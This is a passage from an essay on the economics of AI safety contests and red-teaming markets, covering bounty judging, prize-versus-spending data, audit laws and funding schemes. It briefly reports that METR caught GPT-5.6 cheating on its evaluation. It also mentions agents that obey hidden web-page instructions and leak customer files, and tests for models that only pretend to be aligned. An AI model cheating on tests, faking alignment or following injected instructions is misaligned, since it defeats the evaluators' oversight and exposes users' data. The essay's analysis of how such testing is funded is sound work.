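None of these remedies lets outsiders see whether the judging was fair. In its biology bounty, OpenAI writes the questions and decides whether an answer counts and whether a partial success earns anything. A participant who thinks the company has wrongly rejected a finding can't publish it for others to assess or, under the GPT-5.5 terms, publish the correspondence. If applicants believe that one valid finding in five will go unpaid, a $50,000 reward is worth $40,000 to them even if they are certain they will produce a valid finding.

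The public likewise cannot tell what it means when a company announces no winner. Perhaps nobody could break the model, few capable people tried, the judges were too strict, or somebody won and the company kept quiet. A company that wants its model to look safe has a reason to prefer the first explanation, whatever happened.

Publishing the hash of the questions and marking rules before testing begins would help a little. An outside referee with access to the file could later confirm that the company hadn't made the test harder after seeing an entry. The hash can't show that the original test was reasonable, and the public could never check the hash directly if the questions stayed secret.

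A referee who could also hear appeals and publish yearly counts would be much more useful. The counts might include applications, accepted testers, claims of success, awards and overturned decisions, and publishing them would not reveal how any attack works. If 50 participants appealed in a year and each case took a specialist two hours at $150 an hour, the reviews would cost $15,000, less than a third of one top reward. The referee would need to know enough biology to judge the answers, and should not depend on the company for future work.

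OpenAI already accepts something like this in other tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published a full report on GPT-5.6 alongside the company's summary. METR had caught the model cheating so often that it didn't consider its main measurement reliable. Readers can compare the two accounts to see whether the company played down anything important. Participants in the biology bounty have no such outside check, but an evaluator could review the decisions under the same confidentiality agreement and publish only its conclusions.

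## When the winner has no product to sell

Confidentiality can prevent researchers from publishing their work. If nobody will buy the winning work, the winner also has no earnings from it to look forward to after the contest. In some of the best-known technology contests, the prospect of later earnings seems to have attracted more investment than the prize itself.

### Teams that spent more than the prize

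The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Scaled Composites, a US aircraft design company, won it in 2004. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, says the company spent about $30 million. Murphy, writing for the X Prize Foundation, which ran the contest, says the winner spent $26 million and all 26 teams together spent nearly $100 million.

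In the simple contest model, entrants' combined spending never exceeds the prize, because otherwise they would lose money on average. Here they spent almost ten times the prize, so the teams must have expected to gain something besides the prize or badly misjudged their chances. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, financed the winning team. According to Murphy, the project also brought in a $120 million contract to build larger ships for the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. Most of that money would go toward building the ships, but a profit of 13% to 17% would have covered the $16 million to $20 million in costs that the prize did not.

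The long-term benefits came slowly. The foundation, now called XPRIZE, credits the contest with starting the commercial space industry, but Virgin Galactic didn't fly its first commercial service mission until 2023. There was also less competition than the number of teams would suggest. Kay reports that only three of the 26 made any kind of test flight, and only the winner tried to claim the prize.

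DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles show more clearly who gets the commercial payoff. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of desert within ten hours. The vehicle that went farthest got stuck after 7.4 miles, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004). DARPA doubled the prize for a second contest in October 2005, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's vehicle was the fastest.

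Applications rose from 106 to 195, but the larger prize can't explain the whole rise. More than 200 people had emailed DARPA about a second contest within three weeks of the first, before officials approved the larger prize.

DARPA (2006) did not let teams charge their expenses to government contracts, so the teams had to find private backers. The Register (2006) reported that the most successful teams relied heavily on donated equipment and built vehicles that cost well over $1 million. Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize* reports that Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, estimated its project cost only about $500,000. The estimates may differ because they count donations differently.

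Spending even Thrun's low figure of $500,000 would have been a poor bet on the prize alone. If each of the 23 finalists had been equally likely to win, the $2 million prize would have been worth about $87,000 to each. Stanford would have needed a 25% chance of winning to justify the expense.

| Contest | Prize won or offered | Reported spending | Spending per prize dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize, winner | $10 million | $26–30 million | $2.60–3.00 |
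| Ansari X Prize, all teams | $10 million | nearly $100 million | nearly $10 |
| Lunar lander contest, Masten Space Systems | $1.15 million | about $2.5 million | $2.17 |
| 2005 driving contest, Stanford | $2 million | about $500,000 | $0.25 |

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) points out that universities won DARPA's driving challenge, as they did in both 2005 and 2007. Universities don't sell cars, but Volkswagen, which backed Stanford, does. Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008) described the 2007 winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, as a huge investment whose sponsors expected a big payoff. So a team with no product of its own can still benefit from a commercial payoff if a backer expects to earn it.

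Some losing teams had products to sell as well. Oshkosh Truck finished outside the time limit in 2005, but within four months it had demonstrated the technology in a military supply vehicle. Team Gray, which came fourth, later offered complete driverless vehicles for about $365,000 each. These carried a laser sensor from Velodyne, the company behind Team DAD. Team DAD had used an early version of the sensor in the 2005 race but dropped out after 26 miles.

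Promoters of prizes cite the ratio of teams' spending to prize money to show how much research a sponsor can get for its money. Diamandis, who founded the X Prize Foundation, claims that teams typically spend 10 to 40 times the purse. Rethink Priorities found reported ratios of 2 to 50 and guessed that the average large prize draws 2 to 10 times its value in private money, but hadn't checked the underlying figures. The ratios also don't account for what companies would have spent anyway. Challenge Works (2026), which runs challenge prizes, acknowledges that systematic evidence on their causal effect is still emerging.

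Kay reports that some experts recommend a purse of a quarter to a third of the expected research costs. This makes sense when the winner can earn the rest elsewhere. But if a safety benchmark costs $100,000 to develop and nobody will buy it, a team would be left $67,000 to $75,000 short even if it won.

NIST's face-recognition tests attract companies without a prize. Developers submit their software free of charge, and NIST runs it on images they haven't seen and publishes results that name the companies. Because NIST ranks the product itself, a company that does well can use the result to sell it to airports, police forces and other customers. A red teamer finds faults in somebody else's product, and a high rank doesn't create customers for those findings.

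### Later sales in the contest model

In the contest model, the winner's commercial payoff W works like extra prize money, since only the winner receives it. W means the profit on later sales after the costs of making and selling the product. People then compete for V + W, and they keep entering until their number is about

√((V + W)/F)

Suppose the prize is $100,000, the fixed cost is $1,000 per entrant, and the winner can earn another $300,000 from later sales. The formula gives 20 entrants, who each put in $19,000 of effort, or $380,000 together.

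| What entrants can gain besides the $100,000 prize | Entrants | Total effort | Effort per prize dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $90,000 | $0.90 |
| A 50% chance that the winner earns $300,000 | 15 | $233,333 | $2.33 |
| A certain $300,000 for the winner | 20 | $380,000 | $3.80 |
| A benefit of $750 for every entrant | 20 | $95,000 | $0.95 |

The last row is the earlier case in which everyone can publish. Removing either the sales or the chance to publish cuts the number of entrants from 20 to ten. But removing the chance to publish lowers total effort by only about 5%, compared with 76% for removing the sales. People work harder for a reward that depends on winning, while a benefit that everyone receives mainly gives them a reason to enter.

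The difference affects how an organiser can make up for the missing sales. Paying each entrant a flat fee of $750 would bring back the missing entrants but very little of the lost effort. To get $380,000 of effort into a few carefully built benchmarks, the sponsor would have to add the whole $300,000 to the prize or find someone else to provide it.

In the model, only the winner can get the payoff, but Velodyne's sensor would have been useful whoever won the driving contests. Sales that don't depend on the result encourage companies to enter, but give them less reason to put in extra work to win. A company may even stop competing once it has a product to sell.

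### Why safety work is hard to sell

The case for expecting little commercial payoff in safety evaluation rests on three claims:

1. The benefit of a test is spread over the public, and most of the people it protects will never pay for it.
2. The most likely buyer is the company whose system is under test.
3. A finding loses most of its value once the company has fixed the problem.

If all three are true, the sponsor has to cover nearly the entire cost of the work, including the efforts of those who lose.

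The first claim treats a safety test as a public good, like a shared dataset. MIT News describes a similar problem in clean technology. If nobody has to pay for carbon dioxide emissions, inventors who want a profit have little interest in reducing them, but a prize can draw attention to the problem. A test that shows whether a model would help someone make a weapon could protect millions of people without any of them paying for it.

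But some safety failures do hurt companies. An AI agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page might send a customer's files to a stranger, and the company using the agent would pay for the damage. That gives the company a business reason to buy testing and protection. The claim is therefore much stronger for biological misuse or deceptive behaviour than for the security of AI agents.

The second claim is partly true, but it doesn't mean that the buyer won't pay. Developers would rather learn about a weakness from a tester than from a newspaper. Four AI companies paid for the prizes in Gray Swan's October contest, which includes attacks on AI agents like the ones they sell.

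A tester who finds a flaw in only one developer's model has trouble getting a good price for it. Suppose the flaw would cost the developer $1 million if criminals found it. The tester can't sell it to a competitor, because it doesn't affect the competitor's model, and threatening to publish it unless the developer pays would be extortion. The developer can offer $5,000, and the tester has no better legal buyer. A method that works on many developers' models is easier to sell, because the tester can choose among customers.

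A single finding loses its value quickly, but the ability to produce more stays valuable because developers release new models several times a year, and each needs testing. People can earn money repeatedly from their skill at finding flaws or from tools that help them do so. A contest that produces a list of faults therefore offers the winner a smaller commercial payoff than one that produces a reusable testing tool, even if both take the same amount of work.

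### A growing market for testers

Few independent evaluators were working on large-scale risks from the most advanced AI in 2023. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues listed six organisations in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), though they didn't claim the list was complete. They couldn't identify any partner for four of the six.

Since then, companies have agreed to buy whole testing firms. The network security company F5 announced in September 2025 that it would acquire CalypsoAI, which tests and protects AI systems, for $180 million. A few months earlier, the software security company Snyk announced that it was buying Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, one of SafeBench's three top prizewinners. So a company that helps build a safety benchmark can also have something to sell, though we can't tell how much the benchmark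 contributed to the sale, since Invariant Labs also had products and skilled staff.

AgentDojo tests whether AI agents withstand attacks, a safety problem that exposes customers to losses of their own. Poser, another SafeBench winner, tests ways to detect a model that only pretends to be aligned. A team like Poser's has less hope of selling its work, because it is hard to think of customers other than a few large developers and government institutes.

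Gray Swan earns money from public contests and private work. Kahn reports that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. It also runs private contests in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards. Gray Swan recruits for this work partly through the public contests, inviting top performers to join its own testing community and work on customer projects.

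This rewards people without a company or product. The best performer in the original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. A developer would have been unlikely to find such a person through a job advertisement. Fredrikson, the chief executive, thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

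Gray Swan's contests can produce useful data as well as recruits. A company with records of thousands of attacks, including the failed ones, can see which defences worked and use this to build better tests and filters. Participants receive prize money but don't automatically get a share of what the company earns from such products. Like FrontierMath's contributors, they should learn about any commercial use before they begin.

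Large developers are also arranging outside help more directly. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. A place in such a programme could be worth more to academics than a small prize if it brings access, funding or a long-term partner.

### What audit laws would add

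A law requiring independent audits would create customers for auditors among companies that might otherwise avoid testing. Illinois law requires audits from 2028, and California's register of AI auditors could help companies find an auditor. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a White House accord to police themselves. The accord provides for an external auditor but is voluntary, so it is a less reliable source of income for auditors than a law would be.

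Even if audits are compulsory, winning a contest may earn an auditing firm little. Suppose ten developers each have to spend $200,000 a year on an audit, and winning a respected contest raises a firm's chance of getting each contract from 10% to 15%. The firm can expect another $100,000 a year in revenue. If it keeps 20% as profit, winning is worth $20,000 a year, well short of the $300,000 in the model. A firm that enters a contest in 2026 also has to wait for the Illinois requirement to take effect.

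An academic team that wins a contest may gain nothing from audit laws. Auditors need staff, insurance and procedures that a court would accept, and the creators of a good public benchmark usually have none of these. An auditor can use the benchmark for free and charge the client for running it. Audit laws will therefore mostly help contest participants who already run a testing business or want to work for one.

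Demand for the skills that contests test depends largely on what an audit has to include. If a company only has to show that it followed its own procedures, an accountant may be more useful than a red teamer. If the audit must include fresh attempts to break a model, demand for those skills would be higher. But if developers can choose any auditor on the register, some will look for the cheapest or least demanding one. A contest that measures how many planted faults each auditor finds could help auditors attract clients, as NIST's rankings do for face-recognition companies, because it would rank the service they sell.

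### What a sponsor can offer instead of sales

The simplest substitute is a follow-on contract. A sponsor might promise the winning team $150,000 to maintain its benchmark for two years. If the work costs the team $120,000, the contract adds only $30,000 to its payoff. In the model, that raises the number of entrants from 10 to 11 and total effort from $90,000 to about $118,000. Unlike extra prize money, the contract also pays for maintenance, which benchmarks need and prizes rarely cover. The sponsor should attach conditions to the promise, because the team that writes the best test may be bad at maintaining it.

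With an *advance purchase commitment*, buyers promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. In 2009, donors pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines. AI developers could do the same for safety tests. If five of them each agreed to pay $80,000 for an independent test, and serving each customer cost $20,000, the winner would earn the $300,000 in the model. The organiser would get 20 entrants and $380,000 of effort while paying only its own $100,000 prize.

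The developers would have to commit to paying before they saw the test, and their payment couldn't depend on how well their models did. Someone independent would have to decide whether the test met the standard, because otherwise a developer could avoid paying by rejecting a test that made its model look bad. The standard would also be difficult to write, because the organiser can require reproducible results and expert-verified answers but can't specify exactly which unknown danger the test should reveal.

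Developers can also promise to run the winning test and publish the result in their next model report. This would require some computing, and a poor result might embarrass them. Researchers could expect citations and evidence that their work affected a real decision. Large AI companies already use ABC-Bench without having bought it. But developers can drop a benchmark from their next report without saying so when a model does badly. Researchers would value a promise to publish the results for the next three models, good or bad, much more than a promise to "consider" the test.

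A job is a suitable prize for people who are good at the work but can't yet prove it. If a winner is offered $120,000 a year and could have earned $110,000 elsewhere, the offer is worth only about $10,000 a year to them. It may be worth nothing to a professor with a permanent post. If the tested companies hire the best red teamers under confidentiality agreements, later public contests will have fewer experienced independent testers.

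### Paying for open release

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the tools for repairing software flaws were meant to be open-source, so anyone could read, use and change their code. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call the two-year contest the largest to date for fully autonomous systems of this kind.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) provided for $29.5 million in prizes and made all of them subject to an open-source requirement.

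| Stage | Prizes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from small businesses, early 2024 | up to seven of $1 million | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | up to seven of $2 million | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

The planned schedule awarded 71% of the money before the final. A small business could receive its first million for a written concept, before showing a working system. This made the contest less risky for teams than the X Prize, where they had to raise all their money privately and only the first to succeed received anything. The contest also resembled DARPA's 2007 driving contest, whose $24 million budget, Kay reports, included $12 million in early funding for teams and only $3.5 million in prizes.

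DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced that Team Atlanta won the final. According to the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*, all seven finalists are releasing their systems, and the public can also use the contest's infrastructure and test problems. The sponsor thus got the losing finalists' work released too, which a prize for only the best entry would not have done.

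Requiring open release makes sense when many people could use a tool but wouldn't pay a commercial price for it. Suppose a testing tool would be worth $10,000 each to 30 organisations and $5,000 each to another 170. A seller who charges $10,000 earns $300,000 from the 30 and excludes the other 170. If the sponsor instead pays the winner $300,000 and requires open release, all 200 can use the tool, and the total benefit is $1.15 million.

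Someone also has to maintain a tool after its open release. Trail of Bits, a security company, won $3 million for second place. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reports that the company planned to reinvest much of the money, partly to maintain and develop Buttercup, its open-source tool. Few academic teams with a $20,000 prize could afford to do that. A sponsor can hold back part of the prize and pay it out over two or three years, as long as the tool still works.

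A team that releases its code can still charge for installing the tool, adapting it or training people to use it, and customers may hire the people who know it best. For teams that want to sell licences, one compromise comes from the 2007 driving contest, where teams that took early funding kept the rights to their inventions but gave the US government a licence to use them. A safety sponsor could similarly let the winner charge companies while universities and public testers use the tool for free. Access to dangerous test questions needs to be restricted under any licence.

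### Whether sales would distort safety testing

Some people may be glad that safety testing has little commercial payoff, because sales would influence which risks researchers study. For example, two contests might each offer a $100,000 prize. One is about attacks on business software, and its winner could earn another $300,000 from sales. The other is about chatbots that encourage vulnerable people to harm themselves, and nobody would buy the result. The model predicts $380,000 of effort for the first and $90,000 for the second, regardless of how much harm each risk causes.

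Participants who hope for work from a developer may also hesitate to submit a finding that embarrasses it. A sponsor can discourage such findings through its choice of task, since a developer is unlikely to fund a search for the failure it would least like the public to know about. The sponsors of Gray Swan's October contest included companies that sell the kind of system under attack, though this doesn't show that the tasks were unfair.

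Gruetzemacher and colleagues had similar concerns about the evaluators working in 2023, describing a field with limited diversity, limited independence and perverse incentives. Evaluators who worked with the leading laboratories appeared to concentrate exclusively on extreme risks and to neglect other large-scale harms. The choice of partner seems to have influenced which risks evaluators studied, even though work on extreme risks had few ordinary customers and offered hardly any product to sell.

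Removing commercial rewards would therefore not make testing neutral. Academics prefer results they can publish, charities have their own priorities, and governments may not want to embarrass national companies. A sponsor can instead put more prize money into contests that don't lead to sales. Splitting $500,000 equally between the two contests above would produce about $526,000 of effort on business software and $233,000 on vulnerable users. Giving $100,000 to the business software contest and $400,000 to the other would produce $380,000 of effort on each.

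Developers can still contribute money without controlling its use. Several could pay into a common fund, and an independent organiser could choose the tasks, judge the entries and decide when to publish. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators to coordinate testing. The consortium could reduce duplication and draw attention to neglected risks, but its rules would have to stop its developer members from vetoing tests of their own models.
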